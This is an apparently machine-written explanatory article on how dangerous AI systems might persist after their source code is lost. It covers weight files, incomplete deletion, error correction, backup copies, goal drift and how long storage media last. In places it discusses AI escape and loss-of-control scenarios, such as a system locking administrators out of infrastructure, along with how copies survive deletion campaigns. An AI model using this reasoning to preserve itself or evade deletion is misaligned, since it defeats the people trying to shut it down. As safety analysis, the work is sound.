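# Loss of Source Code and the Long-Term Persistence of Dangerous AI Systems

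## What it means for an AI system to lose its code

The persistence of AI systems concerns whether a deployed system can keep running, lie dormant in storage or be rebuilt after its original code is lost. This matters for AI safety because the obvious responses to a dangerous system are to repair it, switch it off or delete it, and each can fail once the code is missing or copies have spread. It also matters for the study of the very long run, where the philosopher William MacAskill has asked what would follow if a catastrophe set civilisation's technology back by a century or more.

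Few researchers have studied the question directly. Most of the evidence comes from related subjects such as reverse engineering and digital preservation, and much of it concerns ordinary programs. It needs some adapting, because "losing the code" means something rather different for a neural network than for a program that somebody wrote.

### Programs that somebody wrote

Source code is text that a programmer writes in a language such as C, with names and comments that other programmers can follow. A program called a compiler translates it into machine code, the instructions that a processor carries out. Users of commercial software normally receive only the machine code. They can run it as long as they have a suitable machine, even if the source code no longer exists.

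Without its source code, a compiled program is hard to understand or change. *SoK* (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attempts to recover source code with language models, describes compilation as destructive and one-way. The compiler strips out variable names, custom data structures and the familiar structure of the program's logic. If it also optimises for speed, it rearranges the rest, for instance by copying small functions into every place that calls them. Many different source texts can compile to the same machine code, so nobody can recover the original with certainty.

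Tools called decompilers can partly recover lost source code by turning machine code into C-like text. This text keeps the low-level behaviour but is hard to read, with tangled jumps and fragmented data types. Language models can make it far more readable by guessing the lost names and structures, but they can also produce clean, plausible code that does something subtly different from the original. When Kohli and colleagues tested the leading methods on 45,000 samples covering nine processor architectures, performance fell where the compiler had optimised aggressively, and separate tests on languages other than C went much worse. Someone trying to repair a safety-critical program may be better off with an ugly but faithful translation than with clean-looking code that contains a subtle error.

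The alternative is to ignore the inside of the program and copy what it does. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2026) gave nine language models 200 programs that they could run but not read, along with the user documentation, and asked them to write new programs that behaved the same way. About 249,000 hidden tests compared the new programs' outputs with the originals'. No model matched any program completely, and the best one passed at least 95% of the tests on only 3% of the tasks. Stronger models have come out since May 2026, when the results were reported, so the results are best read as a lower bound on what models can now do.

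When the owner of a popular open-source program loses its source code, other people usually still have copies. In a side experiment in the same work, Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access but forbade them to cheat. Automated judges flagged the three stronger models for cheating on 20 to 36% of tasks, mostly for looking up the original source code online. The judges often disagreed, so these rates are rough.

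### Networks that nobody wrote

Comparatively little of a neural network's behaviour is in the code people write for it. The behaviour comes from the weights, often billions of numbers that training adjusts until the network's outputs fit its data. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, which accompany its definition of open-source AI, contrast large language models with the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Humans programmed the kernel, developers can read its source, and anyone can reliably rebuild the working version from that source. Even the creators of a large language model find it hard to repeat a training run reliably.

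Training code is a poor analogue of source code because it describes only the procedure that found the weights. Even with the complete training code, a researcher cannot look up what a particular weight does, because nobody decided what it should do. Losing the training code therefore leaves the weights about as hard to read as before. Losing the training data too would make the model somewhat harder to understand, since the data help researchers study it, but this would be a much smaller setback than losing the only human explanation of a program.

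Changing an orphaned network is also easier than changing an orphaned program. The component guide in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) states that anyone who has the trained weights and the model architecture can run the model or fine-tune it (train it a little further on new examples) with very little computing power. Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, the preferred form for modifying a system includes the training code and detailed information about the data as well as the weights. Both can be right, because fine-tuning can adjust what a model does, but removing part of its original training and starting again requires the rest of the materials.

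### What each part is for

Seven parts of a working system matter most for persistence, though there are longer inventories of what goes into a model. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) lists 17 components, including the research paper and the evaluation data, and *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) sorts its own list into datasets, code and weights.

| Part | What it does | If it disappears |
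|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine the model's outputs | The system stops, and only a new training run can replace them |
| Inference code | Loads the weights and computes the outputs | The system stops until someone rewrites the code |
| Tokenizer | Converts text into the numbers the network processes, and back | The system stops being usable until someone restores the conversion table |
| Training code | Produces weights from data | The system keeps running, but reproducing it becomes harder |
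| Training data | Supply the examples for training | The system keeps running, but reproducing it becomes harder |
| Agent software | Connects the model to tools and feeds the results back to it | The model still answers, but stops acting by itself until someone rewrites the software |
| Hardware | Carries out the calculations | The system stops until someone finds another machine with enough memory |

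The weights are the only part that the system cannot run without and that nobody can simply write again. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* states that an actor can do nothing with the weights alone, because running the model also requires inference code. It also notes that developers often put protective code, such as filters that block harmful requests, inside the inference code. Someone who revives a model by writing new inference code has no technical need to write new filters, so the revived system could be less restrained than the original.

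Agent software is replaceable mainly because it is small. One widely used example, mini-SWE-agent, has about 9,000 lines of Python (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). The median program in the tests by Yang and colleagues was close to that size, at 8,635 lines. A replacement agent also need not match the old one's behaviour exactly. Hardware is flexible too, since a model file in the popular GGUF format can run on an ordinary processor, Apple's chips or many kinds of graphics card, according to VIPS's teaching page *GGUF Format*.

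The table leaves out tacit knowledge, which is what practitioners know how to do but have not written down. A finished model runs without it, but anyone who has to train a replacement may find it the hardest thing to recover.

### What a weight file contains

A model with 30 billion parameters, or weights, takes up about 60 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight and about 15 GB at 4 bits (half a byte). Either file fits on a memory stick. Files at 4 bits are slightly larger than this calculation gives because they also store scaling factors. For the 16-bit case, Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing*, documentation from the main site for sharing models, lists the language model BLOOM at 176,247,271,424 parameters. BOINC AI's *metadata parsing*, a copy of the same documentation, gives its total size as 352,494,542,848 bytes, exactly two per parameter.

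A stranger could work out part of a model's design from such a file. In the safetensors format, which Hugging Face documents, a short header lists the name, number type, shape and position of every block of numbers. One block in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, is named "h.10.ln_1.weight" and contains 768 numbers. An engineer who knows the transformer, the standard design for language models, can recognise this as a normalisation step in the eleventh layer (counting starts at zero) of a network 768 numbers wide. Another header entry, in the BOINC AI copy, describes an attention matrix of 768 by 2,304. Since 2,304 is three times 768, the layer probably computes the three standard inputs to attention, called queries, keys and values, in a single step.

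The matrix shapes don't fully determine the model's design. Attention is divided into parallel parts called heads, and a width of 768 could mean 12 heads of 64 numbers or 6 heads of 128, because the matrix has the same shape either way. The header also lacks several constants, including the one that sets how the model encodes word order, and it doesn't contain the tokenizer, the rule for turning text into numbers. If the tokenizer were missing too, the engineer could count the vocabulary from the size of a matrix but would still have to work out which number stood for which fragment of text, much like solving a substitution cipher with tens of thousands of symbols.

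GGUF files hold much more. The format's specification, Debian's *gguf.md*, provides for the architecture's name, the number of layers and heads, the missing constants, the tokenizer's vocabulary and a template for laying out conversations. Older formats did not record even the architecture's name. GGUF still lacks a computation graph, a step-by-step description of the calculation, which the specification lists as a future extension. A file may contain the word "llama", for Meta's family of models, but the program that opens it must already implement the Llama architecture.

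Someone writing new inference code from a GGUF file alone would therefore have to establish:

- the order of operations within each layer, and the mathematical functions between them;
- whether a conversion program had rearranged the attention weights, as happens with some Llama and Falcon models;
- how to unpack the compressed 4-bit blocks into usable numbers;
- which end of each number comes first, since the specification concedes that a reader has no way to determine this from the file.

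For an engineer familiar with transformers, most of these puzzles have only a handful of plausible answers, which are quick to test because badly wrong code produces gibberish instead of coherent text. A small error in a constant would be harder to catch, because it might make the model only somewhat worse. Someone who had never heard of a transformer would see the same file as 15 GB of numbers with a few cryptic labels.

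### Four kinds of loss

The word "lost" covers four situations that leave different things behind.

1. The owner loses the code while copies keep running. These are orphaned copies. Their behaviour does not change, but the owner's ability to inspect or repair them may.
2. The owner deletes the system while copies survive elsewhere, perhaps on a forgotten backup, with a thief, or with people who downloaded an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run. This is incomplete deletion.
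3. Every copy is gone, but people still know how to build such a system. This is full deletion. The system can return only through a new training run, so the training code, the data and tacit knowledge, all irrelevant to an orphaned copy, now decide the matter.
4. A general collapse destroys the copies, the hardware and the expertise together. Recovery then means rebuilding an industry before anybody can rebuild a model.

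An owner who has wiped the servers often cannot tell whether the deletion is complete, because outsiders may still have copies. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that open-weight models come with "no undo button", because anyone can keep copying the weights indefinitely. A private model that has leaked once is in much the same position, except that its owner may not know about the leak.

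Collapse can also be gradual. A surviving memory stick is of little use to people without computers, but it could become useful again once their descendants have them. That would depend on whether the stick was still readable and, separately, on whether anybody knew what to do with its contents.

### The same system, or an equally dangerous one

The risk from a system that comes back after a loss depends mostly on what it does, not on whether it is strictly the same system. For example, compressing a model from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers alters nearly every weight, because a 4-bit number can take only 16 values, against 65,536 for a 16-bit number. People still download the compressed version and regard it as the same model because it does roughly the same things. Any danger in the original could well survive compression, even though the two models are not strictly identical.

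Other fields already judge equivalence by function. The Open Source Initiative requires enough information about training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system", but it does not require identical weights. Yang and colleagues counted a program as a full success in their tests if its outputs matched, even if it used a different language and different algorithms.

The risk depends on whether the system's dangerous capabilities survive, along with its dispositions, meaning what it tends to do with those capabilities. This standard is in one way much looser than the one for ordinary software. A rebuilt accounting program is useless if it gets 5% of its cases wrong, but a rebuilt model that could help design a pathogen would be no safer if it could no longer write sonnets. By this standard, full deletion also protects less than it seems to. Özcan and colleagues are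 right that nobody can reproduce a model from scratch without its training code and data, but a rival with different code and data may produce another model that is just as dangerous.

A system's dispositions need separate attention because they can change while its capabilities stay the same. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training by fine-tuning it, and standard evaluations often missed the change. A copy that many people modify could remain as capable as the original but become less restrained. A rebuilt system might also have the original's abilities without its bad tendencies.

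This standard is hard to measure. The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, finds no consensus on which capabilities and tendencies would let an AI system escape human control, or how strong they would need to be. It also stresses factors outside the model, such as the tools and permissions that people give it. The same file is less dangerous on an isolated laptop than in control of a power grid. "Equally dangerous" is still the right comparison, but at present it requires judgement because no test can settle it.

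### How irreversible is irreversible?

The *Loss of Control Playbook* uses two scales, severity and persistence, to describe incidents in which humans lose control of an AI system. This is more useful than treating irreversibility as a yes-or-no property, as people often do. Severity covers how many people the incident affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Stix and colleagues divide it into the difficulty of stopping the system from taking further harmful actions and the difficulty of stopping the harmful process it has already started. For example, switching off a system that had released a pathogen would prevent it from doing more harm but would not stop the epidemic.

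Neither component includes repairing the damage. The playbook compares interrupting harm to stopping a row of dominoes partway through its fall, and treats standing the fallen ones back up as a separate task. An incident could therefore score low on persistence and still cause irreparable losses.

The two scales yield three grades of loss of control. "Deviation" covers minor harm that people can contain easily. "Bounded" loss of control covers great damage that people can contain with difficulty. In a scenario by Kalra and Boudreaux (2025), for example, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and they slowly recover it by pulling machines offline. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and of the greatest possible severity, with human extinction as the main example. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 12 scenarios concrete enough to grade, of which eight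 were bounded and four were strict.

The playbook's placement of scenarios has an important flaw for dormant copies, meaning stored copies that are not running but that someone could start again. The playbook uses estimated economic damage as a stand-in for severity, on a logarithmic scale where each tenfold increase in cost adds just under 7 points out of 100, and then uses the same estimate for persistence. It acknowledges that the two need not be equivalent, but using one number for both axes puts every scenario on the diagonal, where persistence always equals severity. A dormant copy may do no economic damage for decades while being almost impossible to find and erase, so the dollar figures miss a kind of persistence that the playbook's own definition can include.

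An AI system's persistence also depends on who has to stop it. A situation can usefully be called irreversible when the people who would have to undo it could not do so with any resources they could realistically obtain. By this definition, the release of a model's weights may be irreversible for the company that released them, but only very expensive to reverse for a coalition of governments that can search data centres and control the supply of chips. After a collapse, the people who had to undo the situation would have far fewer resources than either, though a stored copy could not harm them as long as they had no computers.

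## Theory: whether digital systems and their goals can be preserved indefinitely

In theory, an AI system could remain unchanged, down to the last bit, for millions of years if people or machines kept replacing its hardware. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the fullest case for this in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). They ask whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, would make lock-in technically feasible. Lock-in is a state in which some feature of civilisation becomes extremely hard to change for a very long time. They focus on powerful institutions that want to preserve their values. A dangerous leftover system may have no institution behind it, so not all of their reasoning applies.

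Their argument about information begins with the claim that computers can store complicated values. Writing does this badly; the Bible, for example, does not record enough of its writers' views for anyone now to work out what they would have thought about a dilemma created by modern technology. An institution with AGI could instead store a whole mind, such as an AI system that had spent a long time learning what the founders meant, or a whole-brain emulation (a detailed digital copy of a human brain). The institution could start up this mind whenever a new question arose. Today's weight files are a crude version of the same thing, since they contain no list of rules, but the models they store still produce an answer to almost any question.

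The argument also relies on error correction, which means storing data with enough redundancy that a computer can detect damaged parts and restore them exactly. This protects the stored mind from small faults. Keeping copies in many distant places protects it from larger ones. If an earthquake destroys one copy, the keepers can replace it by duplicating another. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could then wipe out the information.

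They claim only that this is feasible, and say little about whether anyone is likely to do it. They consider their claims about storing information solid, but are less sure that AI systems would keep pursuing their original goals. They are most confident about periods of millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation that accepted complete stagnation could probably avoid changing its values for that long.

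### How error correction works

The simplest method is to store every bit three times, so that 1 becomes 111. If one of the three copies flips, leaving 101, the computer takes a majority vote and restores the 1. Suppose each stored bit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping between checks. The vote fails only if at least two of the three copies flip, and the probability of that is about 3 × (1/1,000)², or 3 in a million. With five copies of each bit, at least three must flip, and the probability falls to about 1 in 100 million. Each extra pair of copies cuts the error rate roughly 300-fold.

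Cleverer methods need much less space. For example, a computer can arrange 100 bits in a ten-by-ten grid and add a check bit to each row and column, recording whether the number of ones is odd or even. If one bit in the grid flips, one row check and one column check will fail, and the wrong bit is where they cross. This takes 20 extra bits, compared with 200 for storing everything three times. The method can't correct two flips in the same grid, so practical codes are more elaborate. The noisy-channel coding theorem shows that for long enough messages, a small fixed proportion of extra storage can make errors as rare as anyone likes. The best modern codes need only slightly more extra storage than the theoretical minimum.

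The 60 GB model from the previous section contains 480 billion bits. If each stored bit had, for illustration, a 1 in 100 billion chance of flipping on any given day, a single uncorrected copy would pick up about five wrong bits a day. If a computer stored every bit five times and corrected the copies by majority vote each day, the chance of even one wrong bit after a billion years would be about 2 in a billion. The five copies would take up 300 GB. This calculation assumes that flips are independent, that the voting never fails and that somebody replaces the hardware whenever it wears out.

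A similar method protects a running system. Engineers can break a calculation into parts, run each part on several machines and pass on the most common answer. The redundancy needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a calculation of a trillion steps needs about twice as much as one of a million.

Error correction requires that data be stored in discrete units, as it is in almost all AI systems, and that errors be independent. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of a meteor hitting a computer. No error-correcting code can save the data inside, because all the bits are destroyed at once.

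Data storage specialists are less confident than this arithmetic suggests. *Keeping Bits Safe* (Rosenthal, 2010) calculates that, if random bit flips were the only threat, each bit in a petabyte (a million gigabytes) would need a half-life about 60 million times the age of the universe for the data to have an even chance of lasting a century undamaged. By the same calculation, each bit in the 60 GB model would need a half-life about 3,400 times the age of the universe. No affordable test can confirm that a storage system is this reliable, and real systems are also exposed to software bugs, operator mistakes and attacks.

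Weight files may not need to be preserved perfectly. A model still works after its weights are compressed to 4 bits each, so damage to a few thousand weights might make no noticeable difference. But that damage could also ruin the model, because a flipped bit in a weight's exponent, which sets its scale, can turn a tiny weight into an enormous one.

### How many copies, and who replaces them

Suppose someone keeps five copies of a model, and each has an independent 5% chance of being lost in any year. These numbers are illustrative, and real storage media vary widely. If the keeper replaces lost copies every year, the model disappears only if all five copies fail in the same year. The probability of that is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million, in any year and about 1 in 32,000 over a century.

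If nobody replaces lost copies, a single copy has a 0.95¹⁰⁰ chance of lasting a century, or about 0.6%. The chance that at least one of the five lasts is about 3%.

A better storage medium would help, but much less than upkeep. Halving the annual loss rate from 5% to 2.5% would raise the chance that at least one of five unattended copies survives a century from 3% to 34%, but the chance over a thousand years would still be only about 1 in 20 billion. The frequency of upkeep also matters a great deal. If the keeper replaced lost copies once a decade instead of every year, the risk of losing all five within a century would rise from 1 in 32,000 to about 1 in 10.

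If there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a shared catastrophe that destroys every copy at once, that catastrophe is about 300 times as likely as five independent losses in one year. It therefore almost entirely determines how long the model lasts. The table gives the chance that at least one copy survives.

| Arrangement | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five copies, no replacement | 3% | Practically zero | Practically zero |
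| Five copies, yearly replacement | 99.997% | 99.97% | 99.7% |
| Five copies, yearly replacement, shared catastrophe | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| Ten copies, yearly replacement, shared catastrophe | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Doubling the number of copies makes no visible difference if the copies share a risk. Rosenthal makes the same point about identical storage systems, where one software bug can damage the same data in every copy. Five copies with different owners and kinds of equipment may therefore be safer than fifty in one company's data centres.

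Even without shared risks, five copies would not last forever. On these assumptions, all five would fail in the same year about once every 3 million years. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, prove that a keeper can make indefinite survival possible by adding copies very slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the time elapsed. Here, the keeper could add a sixth copy after 10 years, a seventh after 100, an eighth after 1,000 and so on. There would be only 14 copies after a billion years, but the chance of losing them all at any point in the future would be about 6 in a million. Sandberg and Armstrong add that shared risks would dominate in reality, and that beyond a certain point extra copies would not help.

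Some shared risks are very small. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction or permanent collapse this century. That is about 1 in a million per year, a hundredth of the figure in the table. They expect an AI civilisation to survive most such disasters, since it could run on nuclear power or stored energy while dust blocked the sun.

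A volcanic winter would not harm a memory stick in a drawer, but it could kill the people who would have copied it. The first row of the table would then apply to the stick instead of the second. Many copies could make up for this for a while. With 1,000 unattended copies, the chance that at least one lasts a century is 99.7%. Over a thousand years, no realistic number would be enough, because each copy's chance of lasting that long is about 5 in 100 billion trillion.

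Anyone trying to get rid of a dangerous system would want to create a risk shared by all its copies. Destroying copies one at a time achieves little if people replace them faster than they are destroyed. A deletion campaign has to reach all of the copies within one replacement period, or stop people from making new ones.

### Exact files and changing behaviour

Three things might persist separately: the bits, the ability to run them, and the system's goals or behaviour. Everything so far concerns the bits.

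Keepers can preserve much of the ability to run a file in the same way they preserve the file itself, because inference code is also data. They can also store an emulator, a program that imitates an obsolete machine. But the emulator needs a machine to run on, so eventually somebody must have either working hardware or instructions good enough to build it. People also need the skills to maintain old code. In *When Software Ages Badly*, the computer scientist John Regehr cites the novelist Vernor Vinge's idea of programmer-archaeologists, professionals who would look after enormous accumulations of old code, and suspects that the world may already be close to needing them.

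Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that error correction does not protect against "unpredictable changes that arise from correct processing of data". An AI system that acts in the world has to learn, and learning might change its goals even if every bit is stored and processed perfectly. The danger is greater if its goals are spread throughout the network, as human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, than if they are stored in a separate file that learning doesn't change. The meaning of a goal can also shift when the concepts behind it do. For example, a system told to protect a company's customers would have to decide what that meant after the company had dissolved.

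Finnveden and colleagues suggest several ways for an institution to limit drift. It could:

- reset its AI systems often to an earlier version that it had tested thoroughly;
- start fresh copies of the original system for important decisions, brief each one differently and let them compare their conclusions;
- have less experienced copies supervise those that had learned more;
- take a majority vote among many copies, which would remove random drift;
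- keep its systems away from arguments that tended to change their values, even if this meant halting progress in philosophy.

A dormant copy gets the benefit of the first method without needing an institution. It cannot learn while it is in storage, so if someone starts it after 200 years, it will have the same dispositions as when it was saved. Those dispositions might lead to quite different actions in a changed world. For example, a habit of deferring to a particular company's staff would not restrain the system if the company no longer existed.

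*Survival Strategies* (2008) analyzes mathematically what it would take for anything to survive forever and distinguishes two approaches, being many and being smart. It finds that survival through intelligence runs into problems when the survivor can modify itself. This difficulty applies to a self-improving system that depends on outwitting threats, but not to widely copied weight files, which rely on being many.

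### Would a running system keep its goals?

Tomasik's *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* gives two reasons why civilization might do so. First, an agent with a goal has an incentive to protect it. If somebody altered a book-loving agent so that it enjoyed burning books, its future self would destroy what it now values, so it should go to great lengths to prevent the change. Second, goal preservation may be easier to enter than to leave, just as a golf ball rolling at random may eventually fall into a hole and then stay there until something knocks it out.

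Tomasik nevertheless leans towards thinking that goal preservation is hard. Future AI may be more like an economy than a single agent, with many parts pursuing their own ends and no central statement of goals to protect. Digital minds are also much easier to edit than human brains, whose slow evolution has probably helped keep some human values stable. AI could therefore make values change faster unless there is a determined effort to prevent it.

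Self-improvement makes the problem worse. Suppose each modification has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the system's goals. The chance that the goals are still intact is about 37% after a million modifications and practically zero after a billion. A system could avoid this by proving that each change was safe, but Tomasik doubts that such proofs are practical for systems built from neural networks that nobody fully understands.

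Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about competition. Finnveden and colleagues imagine an institution with no serious rivals, which can therefore test every change for years or stop improving altogether. Tomasik thinks rival AI systems may have to improve quickly even if this makes their goals less stable. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Tomasik quotes, similarly expects competition to make the values of AI systems drift, although he accepts that designers might protect those values by keeping them small, separate and redundantly stored. Both views could be right, depending on how much competition there is. A dangerous system that escaped into a world full of other capable AI systems would be closer to the situation Tomasik describes, at least at first.

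Drift would not necessarily make such a system safe. A system that starts out pursuing one company's profits might end up pursuing a different goal after thousands of modifications. It might also be more capable than before, and random change does not favour goals that suit humans. Tomasik expects that enough drift could leave future values almost completely alien to people today. Drift could also make a harmless system dangerous. It would reliably reduce the danger only if it also damaged the system's abilities.

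### Errors that a reference copy cannot reveal

Critics of the error-correction argument point out that error correction works because a computer can compare a damaged file with a correct one. Behaviour often has no correct version to compare against. A filter can block the word "kill", but the word may be harmless if the sentence is about a parliamentary bill rather than a person. Someone may also have trained a model to behave well until it receives a particular input, and error correction would preserve this hidden trigger along with the rest of the model.

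Majority votes have a similar weakness. They remove random mistakes, but if every copy has the same flaw in its reasoning, a bad argument could persuade them all. Shared risk is therefore a problem for judgement as well as storage. Finnveden and colleagues' most extreme remedy, keeping the systems away from such arguments, requires something that can recognise a dangerous argument without being persuaded by it.

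These points mostly add to the concern about dangerous systems. An institution might struggle to keep a good system good, but a system that is already dangerous can remain dangerous even if its behaviour doesn't stay correct by anybody's standard.

A more radical objection is based on evolution. Hardware wears out, so a fully self-sufficient AI system would have to keep building and installing replacements. It would contain many variants, such as different learned skills, software settings and chip designs. Variants that were better at getting themselves maintained and copied would become more common, whether or not they served the system's original goals. No controller could stop them all, because it would have to predict the effects of too many variants. Proponents conclude that such a system would come to do whatever sustains its own machinery, and that this would eventually make Earth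 uninhabitable for humans.

Finnveden and colleagues address part of this argument. Biological evolution depends on copying errors, which digital error correction can almost eliminate. They accept that AI systems would still diverge because they had different experiences, but think supervision and frequent resets could keep the differences small. Selection might also be too slow to matter before the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable for complex life, in one to two billion years. Proponents of the argument have suggested that extinction would take at most a few hundred years, but they base this largely on extrapolating energy use and do not calculate how fast selection would act.

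The evolutionary argument is therefore weak as a proof that every AI system must drift. It is more plausible for a loose population of systems that copy and modify themselves with no central version to check against. If it holds there, the drift would favor the systems best at surviving, which would probably also be the hardest to remove.

### Does software rot?

In *Why Does Software Rot?*, Hanson proposes that systems adapted to one context tend to become fragile and harder to adapt to the next. Each new feature relies on existing ones, so changes take more and more work until it is easier to start again. Hanson sees the same pattern in brains, species and product designs. If it also holds for advanced AI, even a system with perfect backups might eventually become obsolete and be replaced by a newer one.

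The computer scientist Daniel Lemire (2015) disputes this, objecting that Hanson offers no mechanism. He reports using a Java programming interface that dates to at least 1998 and has become more flexible through repeated updates. His other examples include the Apache web server and the Linux kernel, which began as a project for one type of processor and now runs much of the internet. Hanson replies by distinguishing a system's architecture, its hard-to-change core, from the content that people can add without disturbing it. In his view, Linux has lasted because its core design suits a stable problem, but developers usually have to start from scratch when a new problem needs a different core.

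The dispute is hard to settle because both accounts fit the examples. Hanson can explain any long-lived program by saying that its architecture happened to suit its problem, so the hypothesis needs a way to identify such programs in advance. In *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (2025), a podcast interview, Hanson still argues that large bodies of code inevitably rot. Scalable Path's *Why Software Eventually Rots and How to Beat the Clock*, an article based on the interview, quotes Hanson as saying that "Large systems that have been modified end up harder to modify."

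It's unclear whether this applies to neural networks. Programmers often have to break a program to restructure it, whereas training changes a network in many small steps and leaves a working model after most of them. A network might still become harder to adapt after years of continual learning. Rot in Hanson's sense comes from modification, so a dormant copy that nobody modifies would not rot, but it might stop running as the machines and software around it changed.

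Hanson's *After Eating It, Software Will Bite The World* forecasts that the world's population will peak in about 30 years and that the economy will then shrink by half every one or two generations. Software suppliers would lose customers and stop maintaining products they could no longer afford to support, which would cause failures among the suppliers that relied on those products. The winners would be people who depended only on simple systems they could mostly maintain themselves.

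A reader commenting on the post objects that language models are already reducing the labour that software requires. This is a serious problem for the forecast, since a shrinking population could maintain far more software with AI's help. But even if Hanson is right, the decline would not necessarily eliminate dangerous AI. A weight file with a short inference program resembles Hanson's simple systems much more than a bank's software does. It could remain usable on old hardware after the complicated defences against it had stopped working.

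### Causing drift on purpose

If stability makes a dangerous system more dangerous, developers could deliberately make it less stable. Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, accepts the argument that digital systems could preserve values almost perfectly, and proposes ways to counteract this. Developers could add random noise to a system's weights while it runs, design it to stop working after a set time, or force it to restart at regular intervals. The group concedes that noise would probably make the system worse at everything, including useful tasks. It also limits the proposals to systems of roughly human ability that cannot redesign themselves.

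Formation Research hopes that a restart would weaken a system's hold on whatever it controlled and give others a chance to intervene, but Finnveden and colleagues treat resetting a system as a way to keep its goals from changing. A restart could therefore help people take back control of a power grid while returning the system to the dangerous goals it started with. Noise and expiry dates affect only copies that contain them, so anyone who had saved the weights before developers added these safeguards could run the older file.

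## Measurements: how long stored models and hardware last without upkeep

The survival odds in the previous section are based on losing 5% of unattended copies each year. That rate looks too high for some kinds of storage, at least over the first 20 or 30 years. Nearly all published lifetimes longer than that are extrapolations, because most of the media haven't existed for as long as they are supposed to last.

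The usual way to extrapolate is accelerated ageing. Engineers heat a sample so that whatever destroys the data happens faster, then calculate how long the same damage would take at normal temperatures. They use the Arrhenius equation:

speed-up = exp[(E / k) × (1 / T_storage − 1 / T_test)]

The two temperatures are in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant, and E, the activation energy, measures how strongly the process responds to heat. In Intel's (2012) example for flash drives, E is 1.1 electronvolts and data fade about 23 times as fast at 66 °C as at 40 °C, so four days at the higher temperature simulate about three months at the lower one. If the true value of E were 0.9, data would fade only 13 times as fast, and the same four days would simulate about seven weeks. An error like this matters far more when someone extrapolates from a short test to 10,000 years.

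| Medium | Lifetime without power | Evidence | Equipment for reading it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash drive | 1 year if worn out, over 25 years if barely used | Heat tests and extrapolation | A computer with the right connector |
| Hard disk | About 80% readable after 20 to 30 years | Field data | The same, plus a clean room if the mechanism has failed |
| LTO tape | Unknown beyond 26 years | No tape is older | A tape drive of a compatible generation |
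| Recordable CD or DVD | At least 13 to 22 years | Field data on 45 discs | An optical drive |
| Archival film | 500 to 2,000 years | Heat tests and suppliers' claims | A camera, a light source and a computer |
| Glass | Over 10,000 years | Heat tests | A microscope and trained decoding software |

### Flash drives

A flash drive, whether a memory stick or a solid-state drive (SSD), stores data as electric charge in tiny insulated cells, and the charge slowly leaks away. Writing data damages the insulation. According to Intel, some electrons then lodge in the damaged spots and escape later, much faster in the heat. Others leak out along paths that the damage has opened, at a rate that heat barely affects. An oven test therefore detects the first process but misses the second, and moderate heat can even repair the leakage paths.

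JEDEC, the industry's standards body, requires a consumer drive to keep its data for a year without power at 30 °C, and a data-centre drive for three months at 40 °C. These requirements apply to drives that have already had as much data written to them as their rating allows, as Dell's *Data Retention Occur with SSD or Nvme Drives* also explains, so they are not typical lifetimes. Intel estimated that one of its consumer models would hold data for about a year when fully worn. It estimated about 3.5 years for the smallest version after five years of ordinary use, and more than 25 years for the largest after one year of use.

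A weight file copied to a new drive and left in a drawer would be close to the best case. But Intel's drives stored two bits in each cell, and many newer ones store three or four. These newer drives have to distinguish 8 or 16 levels of charge in each cell instead of 4, so a smaller leak can corrupt the data. *Errors in Flash-Memory-Based Solid-State Drives* (2017), which includes measurements of three-bit cells left untouched for up to a year, identifies leakage as the main source of errors.

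Flash wears out with use, but it also loses data faster when it sits unused. A powered drive keeps moving data internally, and each move rewrites the charge, so Intel describes retention in active use as effectively unlimited. At a 2026 Library of Congress meeting, the storage researcher Ethan Miller proposed using this effect to build archives from flash drives that regularly read and rewrite their own contents, according to DSHR's Blog's *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026* (2026). Such an archive would depend on continuous upkeep. Lauhoff (2026), presenting IBM's view at the same meeting, considered flash unsuitable for archives.

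### Disks, tapes and optical discs

Hard disks store data as magnetised spots, which fade much more slowly than stored electric charge. Their motors and other moving parts are more likely to fail. Mix's *Inside Iron Mountain* (2024) reports that about a fifth of the 1990s hard disks that clients asked the archiving company Iron Mountain to work on were unreadable. TechSpot adds that drives from that period are failing even when their owners stored them properly, so the cause is mostly ageing in storage rather than wear from use.

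If a fifth of the disks failed over 25 years at a steady rate, a little under 1% failed each year. At that rate, about 40% would still work after a century. This estimate is probably optimistic, since failures may speed up as parts age. The sample also includes only disks that somebody wanted to read, which may be in better or worse condition than the rest.

There is even less evidence about how long tape lasts. Tadic (2026) points out in *Digital Preservation Storage Media Requirements* that LTO, the most common archival format, went on sale in 2000, so nobody can have seen how a 30-year-old LTO tape behaves. Reading a surviving tape also requires a compatible drive, and LTO drives can read tapes at most two generations older than themselves.

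Recordable CDs and DVDs have lasted surprisingly well in one small test. Every year, David Rosenthal, who wrote *Keeping Bits Safe*, rereads a set of old home backups and checks each against a stored checksum, a short code that changes if any of the data change. *2026 Optical Media Durability Update* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) reports that all 45 discs, the oldest from January 2004 and the newest from 2013, still passed in August 2026. He kept them in a fairly warm room with no special precautions, according to *Optical media durability* (DSHR's Blog, 2018).

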